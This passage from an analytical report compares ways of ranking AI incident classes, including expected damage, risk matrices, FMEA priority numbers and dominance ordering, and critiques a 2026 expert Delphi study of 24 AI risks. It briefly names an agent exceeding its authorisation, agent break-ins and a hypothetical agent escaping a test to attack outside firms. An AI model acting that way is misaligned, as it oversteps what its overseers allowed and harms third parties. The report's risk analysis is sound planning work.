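| Biological attack planned with AI | 0.3% | $1,000bn | $3bn | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Attack on infrastructure | 10% | $15bn | $1.5bn | 4 | 4 | 16 |
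| Unnoticed faults in automated decisions | 50% | $2bn | $1bn | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Failure of a widely used model | 20% | $3bn | $0.6bn | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Synthetic-media fraud (cloned voices, faked video) | 90% | $0.5bn | $0.45bn | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Agent exceeding its authorisation | 80% | $0.05bn | $0.04bn | 5 | 1 | 5 |

### Expected damage

Expected damage is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. It is measured in dollars, so the size of the gap between two classes is meaningful. On these figures, the average yearly cost of infrastructure attacks is two and a half times that of failures of a widely used model. The team can also compare the expected damage with the cost of a plan.

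Errors in the estimates can change the ranking, though. The biological attack ranks first at 0.3% a year, but this estimate has the least evidence behind it, and nobody can rule out 0.03% or 3%. At 3%, the attack's expected damage is $30 billion, twenty times that of the next class, while at 0.03% it is $0.3 billion and the attack ranks fifth of six. Even halving the 0.3% estimate would bring it level with the infrastructure attack. Fraud is much less sensitive to errors in its likelihood, because a class with a 90% chance can't become much more likely.

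Expected damage also treats a 0.3% chance of losing $1 trillion as being as bad as a certain loss of $3 billion. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that probability and outcome are not enough to measure a risk, because the decision-maker also has to say how strongly they want to avoid each outcome. It summarises research finding that people feel each extra dollar of loss a little less than the one before. A formula can represent this by raising the loss to a power, typically between 0.5 and 0.8. With a power of 0.7, unnoticed faults rank first and the biological attack ranks fifth.

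That is probably the wrong rule for a government. A loss of $1 trillion could include the collapse of hospitals and food supplies, so the last $100 billion might do more harm than the first. With a power of 1.2, the biological attack scores more than four times as high as the next class, instead of twice as high. A team that simply multiplies is choosing a power of 1 and should at least be aware of that choice.

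### The risk matrix

A risk matrix replaces each estimate with a band. The likelihood scores in the table use the UK register's bands, and the damage score goes up at $0.1 billion, $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Many organisations then multiply the two scores, while others only colour the cells green, yellow and red.

The infrastructure attack now ranks first with a score of 16. The biological attack scores 10 and ties with fraud, whose expected damage is less than a sixth as large. A biological attack would do 67 times as much damage as an infrastructure attack, but its damage score is 5 instead of 4, which raises the product by only 25%.

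A top band with no upper limit makes this worse. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises work on the oil industry by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They describe a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. It gives a $20 million loss the same score as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

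The ranking also depends on where the boundaries between bands are set. If the fourth damage band started at $20 billion instead of $10 billion, the infrastructure attack's score would drop from 16 to 12, putting it behind unnoticed faults and level with the model failure. Thomas and his colleagues found the same instability when they varied the width of the bands.

They also found that some organisations number their scales the other way, with 1 as the worst score. Five of the 30 papers they reviewed did so. If a team reverses both scales for the six classes and multiplies the scores again, the lowest product marks the worst risk. Unnoticed faults come first with 3, and the model failure comes last with 6. The model failure now ranks below the agent, even though the estimates are unchanged and the agent's expected damage is a fifteenth as large.

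### Why matrices put hazards in the wrong order

The best-known critique is by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. His paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also rate the smaller of two risks higher. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

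The share of clear comparisons is low partly because a matrix cannot order two hazards in the same category, and also because of the shape of the cells. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains this second cause with a graph of probability against impact. Points with the same expected damage lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a higher impact needs a lower probability to give the same product. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them. The worst corner of one cell can therefore be a bigger risk than the mildest corner of a cell with a higher rating.

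The six classes form 15 pairs, and a reader who sees only the cells can rank just three of them by expected damage. In all three, the agent ranks below the other class. The infrastructure attack, for example, is in a cell that covers probabilities from 5% to 25% and damage from $10 billion to $100 billion, so its expected damage could be anywhere from $0.5 billion to $25 billion. Unnoticed faults could be anywhere from $0.25 billion to $10 billion, so the reader can't tell which of the two is worse. The matrix scores put 11 pairs in the right order, but a reader without the original estimates could not know which 11.

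Cox also asked what a matrix would need to be at least roughly reliable, and set three requirements:

- Every hazard in a red cell must be a bigger risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- A small increase in likelihood and impact must not move a hazard straight from green to red.
- Cells that cover similar levels of risk must have the same colour, at least at the two extremes.

Cox proved that a matrix can meet all three only if its lowest likelihood row and lowest impact column are entirely green and the row and column next to them contain no red. A three-by-three matrix then has just one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. If hazards are spread evenly across the cells, a randomly chosen pair will have one red and one green hazard about 12% of the time. For most other pairs, there is no guarantee that the colours show which hazard is the greater risk.

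The green bottom row is awkward for ranking AI incidents. It has to be green because it includes hazards with almost no chance of happening, and so almost no expected damage. But the lowest band on the UK scale covers everything below 0.2%, so a consistent matrix would colour a biological attack green whether its chance was 0.1% or one in a billion. If the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, a 0.1% chance gives an expected damage of $1 billion a year.

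*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which a matrix gives the smaller risk the higher rating. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the top frequency rating, but the small spill counts as negligible and the large one as marginal or worse. The standard rates the first machine medium and the second high, even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week to the second's ten.

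### Rare and severe, or common and mild

A small example bears out Cox's claim that a matrix can be worse than random. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the setting Cox used, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1, with a boundary between "low" and "high" at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35, and multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.14. Its severity and frequency are both below the boundary, so the matrix rates it low. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of only 0.09, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is above the boundary.

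On this line, every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, but the matrix gives its higher rating to hazards where one number is large and the other small. Always dealing with the higher-rated hazard first would therefore be wrong whenever the ratings differed, while choosing by coin toss would be right half the time.

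The relationship can cause problems without being this exact. Vatanpour and colleagues expect many lists of hazards to show a negative correlation, because risk managers work hardest to make the most serious events rare. Teams also leave out classes that are both rare and harmless, and few hazards that are both common and catastrophic have gone unaddressed, which probably strengthens the correlation. The six invented classes have a rank correlation of −0.94 between likelihood and damage.

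But Cox also wrote in the 2008 paper, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together.

### What defenders of the matrix reply

Organisations have kept using matrices. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, report growing use of them in deciding when to issue natural hazard warnings. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that they overlook how people use matrices. In Talbot's view, a matrix helps people in a workshop start talking and stay on track, and it helps a busy manager see which few risks need attention. Whether one of those risks is third or fourth on the list rarely matters. Talbot adds that choosing what to spend money on is the manager's job, and that most of the flaws appear only when someone uses the matrix alone. In a separate reply, Talbot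 objects that Cox defines consequences badly and likelihoods hardly at all in the examples used to criticise matrices.

Talbot also claims that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. That is false if the estimates are good, since expected damage will order any two classes, but it is closer to the truth if they are poor. Suppose the expected damage of each of the six classes could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Two classes are then clearly different only if one figure is more than nine times the other. Five of the 15 pairs meet that test, compared with the three that the matrix cells settle. The agent is again the lower class in every one. With estimates that bad, a team loses little by using a matrix. It loses more by using one for fraud and other common classes, where the team can count past cases.

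Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data. They placed twelve infections that can spread through donated blood on a matrix, mostly using Canadian figures for how common each was among donors. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the pattern Cox warned about. Even so, every infection rated medium was a bigger risk than every infection rated low. The researchers got a reversal only by adding four artificial infections. However, the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest.

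They concluded that organisations should keep the matrix but not rely on it alone to make decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, though it is based on only twelve infections and rough judgements of severity. It also leaves open whether a matrix improves decisions at all. Thomas and his colleagues looked for published studies showing that it does and found none.

A fair compromise is to use the matrix only for display. The team makes numerical estimates, ranks the classes from them, and then draws the matrix with error bars, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* suggests. *Safety Risk Matrices* also warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates that keep senior managers from seeing a risk, which is a good reason to collect the estimates before anyone sees the matrix.

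### The priority number

Neither expected damage nor the matrix includes visibility. Engineers have long had a method that does, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways in which each part of a product or process could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often it happens) and for how hard it is to detect. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

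priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

*Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) gives the example of a failure that scores 5, 3 and 6, which multiply to a priority number of 90. It also points out that no priority number can fall between 901 and 999. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, so the gap between two failures' priority numbers can depend on which products are possible rather than on how much the risks differ.

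The next table adds an invented detection score from 1 to 5 for each of the six classes, then reverses the scale by subtracting each score from 6.

| Incident class | Matrix score | Detection, 5 = hardest | Priority number | Detection, 5 = easiest | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed faults | 15 | 5 | 75 | 1 | 15 |
| Biological attack | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Fraud | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
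| Infrastructure attack | 16 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Agent | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Model failure | 12 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 60 |

When hidden failures score high, unnoticed faults rank first with 75 and the model failure ranks last with 12. When visible failures score high, the infrastructure attack ranks first with 80, the model failure is second, and unnoticed faults tie with the agent for last. Both directions are legitimate because response teams and policy planners need opposite weights, but readers can't tell from the final numbers alone which one the team used.

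Krisper makes a different complaint, that an easily detected hazard gets a much lower priority number even though the hazard itself is unchanged. The complaint is fair if the number is meant to measure risk. If it is meant to show where inspection would help, lowering it makes sense, but severity and occurrence then need to be on scales that justify multiplying them.

A team can avoid choosing a direction by treating detection as a probability and calculating what each measure would save:

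saving from a response plan = expected damage × share of damage the plan prevents × chance of noticing in time

saving from better monitoring = expected damage × share of damage the plan prevents × increase in that chance

The infrastructure attack would probably rank above the unnoticed faults for planning and below them for monitoring, because the attack is conspicuous and the faults are hidden, as in the earlier comparison.

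### Multiplying scores that only give an order

Both the matrix score and the priority number multiply ordinal scores, which show which item is higher but not by how much. For example, the runner who came second in a race was faster than the one who came fourth, but not necessarily twice as fast. Krisper, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. Few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but writing them as 4 and 3 makes the multiplication look valid.

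The choice of labels can decide the ranking. Suppose the team labels the five damage bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5. The order of the bands and the estimates stay the same, but the biological attack moves from a tie for fourth place to a tie for first with the infrastructure attack, each scoring 32.

Specialists who use the priority number know about this problem. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses it to assess checks on radiotherapy treatment, but acknowledges in its limitations section that statements such as "twice the risk" are not formally valid unless the scores represent well-defined intervals, and that averaging scores across raters is also unjustified.

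Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also uses ordinal scores, rating scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance that they would lead to existential catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of humanity's long-term potential. Martin says the scores come from intuition and are meant to show where more research is needed. He concentrates on scenarios that score high on both scales, but also monitors those that score high on only one. The latter matter a great deal when likelihood and damage are negatively correlated. Of the six invented classes, only the infrastructure attack scores at least 4 on both scales, so a rule requiring high scores on both would drop the biological attack. Martin's two scales stand in for probabilities, so if experts gave percentages instead, a reader could validly multiply them.

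A team that knows roughly what its bands mean can fix most of the problem by choosing labels that grow as fast as the bands do. The likelihood bands rise about fivefold at each step, so their labels could be 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The damage bands rise tenfold, so their labels could be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying the two labels gives 125,000 for the infrastructure attack, 62,500 for unnoticed faults, 50,000 for the biological attack, 12,500 for the model failure, 6,250 for fraud and 625 for the agent. This matches the order by expected damage, except that the biological attack is third instead of first. If the team adds a sixth band for damage of $1 trillion or more, the biological attack scores 500,000 and ranks first.

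Adding logarithms gives the same order as multiplying the original values. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a matrix from the International Maritime Organization that adds a frequency index and a severity index to get the logarithm of the risk. Adding the indices is only right if one step means the same multiple on both axes. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic scales separate hazards better when their risks differ greatly in size. These scales are still coarse. The ministry notes that with tenfold bands on both axes, the largest risk in a cell can be 100 times the smallest.

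Labels that multiply from one level to the next also seem to help readers. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Holly Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested matrices on members of the British public, using the register's likelihood bands and hypothetical floods. In an experiment with 1,273 people, the researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. People who saw labels from 1 to 625 scored 10.4 out of 18 on questions comparing risks, compared with 7.6 for those who saw labels from 1 to 5. In an earlier experiment with 1,426 people, participants did not answer such questions significantly better with a standard matrix than with a short paragraph of text.

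### What the car industry did

The car industry was one of the heaviest users of the priority number, but in 2019 its main handbook replaced it with a method called action priority. AIAG (2019), an American industry group, announced that June that it had merged its manual with the one from the German carmakers' association, VDA. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), one reason for the merger was that suppliers to both European and North American carmakers had to work with two sets of scoring tables, which caused confusion. The engineering body SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a separate standard for the same kind of analysis, has since introduced action priority too.

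Quality Digest (2020) shows how the old priority number could rank two very different faults equally. One fault scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and another scores 3, 8 and 10. Both have a priority number of 240, although the first could kill a customer and the second will annoy many. The older approach dealt with this by requiring attention for any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its priority number, so the formula contributed little to decisions about the most important cases.

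With action priority, the team looks up its three scores in a table instead of multiplying them. The table gives a priority of high, medium or low, with severity counting most, then occurrence, then detection. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number Scores?*, a high priority means the team must find a suitable action or improve its controls, and a medium priority means it should. The result therefore sets out what the team is expected to do rather than a position on a list. A preparedness team could copy this by requiring, for instance, a written plan and a yearly exercise for every class in its top tier.

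Emphasizing severity would also help with the six classes. If a team sorts them by damage score and uses likelihood to break ties, it gets the same order as ranking by expected damage. This works because damage varies 20,000-fold across the six classes, while likelihood varies only 300-fold. But the rule would still put the biological attack first if its chance were one in a billion. The rule is stable because it mostly ignores likelihood, which is reasonable only when nobody can estimate likelihood. Car engineers have less of this problem because they can usually test how often a part fails.

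### Ranking only the pairs that are clear

Dominance ordering ranks one class above another only if the first is at least as bad on all three judgements and worse on at least one. It uses only the order of the scores and does no arithmetic on them, so it is valid for ordinal scores. Relabelling the bands cannot change the result as long as their order stays the same.

This method often ranks few of the pairs. On the original estimates of likelihood and damage, only one of the 15 pairs has a clear order. Fraud is more likely than the agent exceeding its authorisation and does more damage, so it ranks higher. In every other pair, the more likely class is the less damaging one. If the team adds detection and counts hidden events as worse, the one ordered pair also loses its clear order, because the agent exceeding its authorisation is harder to notice than the fraud.

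Scores give a more useful result, because they treat small differences as ties. Unnoticed faults and fraud are both in the top likelihood band, at 50% and 90%, and the faults do more damage, so they now rank above fraud. Without detection, five of the 15 pairs have a clear order:

- unnoticed faults above fraud, the model failure and the agent
- the infrastructure attack above the model failure
- fraud above the agent

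Nothing ranks above the biological attack, the infrastructure attack or unnoticed faults, so they form a top tier. Once the team sets those three aside, nothing ranks above fraud or the model failure, which form a second tier. That leaves the agent at the bottom. These tiers agree with the order by expected damage, but they don't specify whether the biological attack belongs above the infrastructure attack.

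Four of the five clear pairs exist only because the bands treat different estimates as equal, so the result is only as reliable as the bands. One band treats 50% and 90% as equal, which is defensible when the estimates could easily be off by that much, but it also treats 26% and 99% as equal, which is harder to justify. A better rule is to ignore any difference smaller than the likely error in the estimates, wherever the band boundaries fall.

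Dominance also handles extreme classes badly. Nothing else on the list does as much damage as the biological attack, so nothing can rank above it, however unlikely it is. A team can prevent this by setting a minimum likelihood for the top tier. It should also recalculate expected damage at both ends of each plausible range. The agent ranks last whether the chance of the biological attack is 0.03%, 0.3% or 3%, so a team can reasonably put off planning for the agent. The biological attack ranks anywhere from first to fifth, so putting it in the top tier is a decision to be cautious, and the team should say so.

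### Plans that depend on the same thing

Even a correct order can lead to poor choices if the team works down it until the money runs out. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this approach can miss the best set of measures when the measures' uncertain benefits are correlated, as they often are.

Suppose a team can fund only two plans. The plans for the top two classes would each save $400 million, but both depend on reaching the same engineer at a laboratory, who answers half the time, so each saves $200 million on average. A third plan always saves $180 million, so it ranks third. If the team takes the top two, it saves $800 million half the time and nothing the other half. If it takes the first and the third, it saves either $580 million or $180 million. The average falls from $400 million to $380 million, but the team always saves something. Many planners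 would prefer the first and third plans for that reason, but no list that scores each plan separately would lead them to that pair.

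## How well 272 experts separated 24 AI risks

However a team combines its estimates, it can rank only the classes that those estimates separate. The best recent evidence on how well experts separate AI risks is a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. The five highest severity scores were almost level, at 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The study's scores probably separate the top of the list from the bottom, but they provide little evidence about the order near the top.

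### Who took part and what they rated

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance research, or at least three substantial contributions to the field. The researchers emailed specialists from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, contacted professional networks and published a form for people to nominate themselves. They invited 826 people by email or through colleagues' suggestions, and 163 (20%) completed the survey.

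The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers say the bank had no influence on the analysis.

In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October and November, they saw charts of the whole panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. All three rounds ended before the agent break-ins of 2026. 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

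Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated lack of transparency. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, so the scores for any two risks come from partly different groups of experts.

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short so that experts wouldn't focus on a particular budget, and they accept that the experts probably imagined different policies.

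MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* converts the points into a score by averaging the level numbers, weighted by the points each level receives. For example, an expert might give 10 points to level 1, 20 to level 2, 30 to level 3, 25 to level 4 and 15 to level 5. The levels then contribute 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.75, for a score of 3.15.

### A scale for ten kinds of harm

The scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them.

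| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Authoritarian takeover |
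| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100bn to $10tn or more | Global democratic collapse |

The financial column has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey beforehand found that too low, partly because some risks already do that much damage every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the level below unchanged. They decided against a sixth level because it would make the survey more tiring without improving it much. One participant asked which level to use for a loss in the gap, and others may have chosen different levels. A large cyberattack could realistically cause a $50 billion loss, so the gap affects some of the events that planners care about most.

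The survey question also didn't specify whether to count one event or add up five years of losses. Some commenters put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, and claimed that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Two experts with the same view of fraud could therefore give very different answers. One who reads the scale that way should give fraud a 100% chance of catastrophe, while one who imagines a single enormous fraud might give it 1%.

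Comparing money with political harm is even harder. The table puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as a $100 million loss, and election interference on the same level as a $10,000 loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. A risk's score therefore depends partly on which column its raters had in mind. Raters probably thought more about elections when scoring false information and more about money when scoring cyberattacks.

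MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate an event that could do several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. This makes it easier for a risk to count as catastrophic. If each of the ten kinds of harm had an independent 1% chance of reaching the top level, the chance that at least one would reach it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. An expert could also give a risk a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die, even though the headline definition of catastrophe mentions a million deaths.

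### The scores

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
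|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each); and inequality and unemployment, and power centralization (11% each).

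Ranking by the chance of catastrophe would change the top five. The panel gave AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals, about a 17% chance of catastrophe and governance failure about 14%, both higher than false information. False information makes the top five because of its ratings in the middle of the scale. The points assigned below catastrophe average 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. The panel was more confident that false information would do at least substantial harm, but less worried that it would be catastrophic.

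A planner should probably pay more attention to the chance of catastrophe than to mean severity. Mean severity counts every step on the scale equally, although the financial thresholds rise a hundredfold at most steps. If a catastrophe typically costs $1 trillion and a severe event $1 billion, catastrophes account for nearly all the expected damage. On those figures, dangerous capabilities have about 1.7 times the expected damage of false information, although their mean severity is only 1% higher.

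### Can the data order the top five?

For five of the risks, the 95% intervals for catastrophe overlap in all ten pairs. This doesn't prove the risks are equal, because the margin of error on the difference between two independent estimates is smaller than the sum of their separate margins. Both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in opposite directions at once.

The estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 8.7 percentage points. Their margins of error are about 4.7 and 4.6 points, which add up to about 9.3, so their intervals overlap. But the margin of error on the difference is the square root of 4.7² + 4.6², or about 6.6 points, so the difference is statistically significant on a standard test.

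The next table applies this calculation to five of the ten pairs, treating the panels as independent. The last column gives the approximate chance that a very large panel of similar experts would rank each pair in the same order.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 points | −7.3 to 8.3 | 55% |
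| Dangerous capabilities above power centralization | 3.5 points | −4.4 to 11.4 | 81% |
| Dangerous capabilities above competitive dynamics | 4.9 points | −1.9 to 11.7 | 92% |
| Dangerous capabilities above false information | 8.7 points | 2.1 to 15.3 | 99.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks above false information | 8.2 points | 0.5 to 15.9 | 98% |

The last two differences are the only ones among all ten pairs that are clearly above zero, and even they could be due to chance. If all five risks were really equal, there would still be a nearly 30% chance that at least one pair would seem to differ. After a standard correction for making ten comparisons, none of the differences is clearly above zero.

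Rank intervals make the same results easier to use. A risk's best possible rank is just below all the risks clearly above it, and its worst is just above all the risks clearly below it. Without the correction, weapons and cyberattacks could rank anywhere from first to fourth among the five, as could dangerous capabilities. Power centralization and competitive dynamics could each rank anywhere from first to fifth, and false information from third to fifth. With the correction, any of the five could hold any rank.

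The gaps in mean severity are even harder to interpret. The study had between 68 and 120 raters for each risk. If individual experts' scores for a risk have a standard deviation of 0.7, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the study would have needed about 3,000 raters per risk to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.05.

The study probably separates risks better across the full list. Experts gave six of the 24 risks less than a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one of those six had an 8% chance and an interval as wide as the one for false information, its interval would run from about 3% to 13%, entirely below the intervals for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. A team could reasonably put those two in a higher tier.

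Readers can use the study's published data to test all 276 pairs of risks. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, about 14 pairs would appear to differ even if all the risks were equal. The fairest test would use only experts who rated both risks in a pair, because comparing each expert's two answers removes the effect of some experts giving high numbers to everything.

Each expert rated both scenarios, so the researchers could compare each person's two ratings. They found a clear drop in severity for all 24 risks. The drops ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 points, seven to eleven times the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked risks. Their size alone would have made them easier to detect than that gap, but the paired design also helped. The paper doesn't report an equivalent test comparing one risk with another.

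### Severity and concern gave different orders

The researchers separately asked the whole panel to pick up to three risks that most concerned them. Everyone saw all 24, so the answers don't depend on who rated which risk.

Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so first place isn't clearly ahead of fifth. But the question does separate the leading risks from the average one, since each risk would have got at most 12.5% if experts had spread their choices evenly.

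Three of these five are also in the top five by severity. The largest gap between the two rankings that the paper highlights is for overreliance on AI, which ranks 8th by concern and 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about well-publicised risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale misses.

Another reason, judging by their comments, is that some experts answered a different question. One deliberately left out risks that governments and companies would probably deal with, and chose overreliance because it develops quietly and is hard to reverse. Another chose loss of human autonomy because it seemed likely to be neglected. Those are good reasons to fund research or prevention, but they don't show that a risk will cause the most harm by 2030. They are also weak reasons to write an emergency plan, which needs an event to respond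 to.

A team running its own survey should ask about damage and neglect separately, because if it asks only what worries people most, it won't know which of the two produced the ranking.

### Why the severity scores are so close

The simplest explanation is that the risks are about equally severe. The study can't rule this out, but several features of its design would have produced similar scores even if the risks differed in severity.

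Some of the 24 risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics overlap with nearly all the others. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's lead researchers, calling competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

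Experts disagreed about how to rate risks whose effects could also be counted under other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to unsafe systems, while another rated lack of transparency as low because its effects belong under other headings. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company rushes to release a model that helps someone start a pandemic. If experts count that pandemic under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons, they would give each of the four risks at least a 10% chance because of the same event.

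Adding the probabilities together would be misleading because one catastrophe can count under several risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If every catastrophe also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%, the same as for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers didn't ask the experts for a combined figure and warn against inferring one.

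The categories are also too broad for most preparedness teams. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal using a chatbot. An agent that escapes a test and attacks outside firms has no category of its own, and could fall under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks, or weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics and power centralization aren't events. Saeri and colleagues used broad categories because their survey was already long, and they suggest dividing the most serious ones in later work.

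The researchers report that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, the width of the published interval, based on 120 raters, implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 27 percentage points, which is larger than their average of 21.5%.

A panel would have about the same average and spread if 70% of its members answered 4% and the other 30% answered 62%, but none of them would believe the average. A planner would learn more from the two groups' reasons, since one group is probably badly wrong.

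The split also matters because each risk had a different set of raters. If only 20% of the raters for another risk belonged to the pessimistic group, its average would be about 16%. The two averages would differ by nearly six points, more than the gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, even if every expert considered the two risks equally dangerous.

The lowest level of the scale covers total losses below $10,000. Almost any problem that affects AI users around the world will exceed that within five years. One expert noted that a single court case over a brief with AI-invented citations could cost that much. Several others gave the lowest level no points because the harm had already happened. When experts barely use the bottom of the scale, their scores bunch together in the levels above.

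A scale that started higher and had more levels at the top would separate AI risks better. Five levels starting at $100 million and rising tenfold would put losses of $2 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion in different levels.

Saeri and colleagues note that people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a survey about its dangers, and that specialists may worry most about their own field. General worry would raise all the scores without changing their order, though it could push them closer together near the top. The order would also change if specialists in some fields exaggerated more than those in others. The researchers could check this by asking some experts to rate risks outside their own field.

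Delphi feedback may also have made the results look more precise than they are. By the final round, the experts had seen each other's answers twice, so their ratings were no longer independent. The intervals show how much the averages might vary with different experts, but they don't account for errors that the whole panel shares.

The overlap between categories and the disagreement about catastrophes are probably the most important of these explanations. Both appear in the experts' comments and in the width of the intervals, and a larger panel would not remove either. A new scale would help with losses that people can count in money, but a planner still would not know whether the 4% group or the 62% group is right.

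### How much weight the 10% figure can bear

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. The interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, already extends just below that level.

The paper's main text makes the stronger claim that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The study's website, MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this, and an MIT Sloan article carries the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds". The frameworks the paper cites are guidelines from two US agencies, including one for dam safety.

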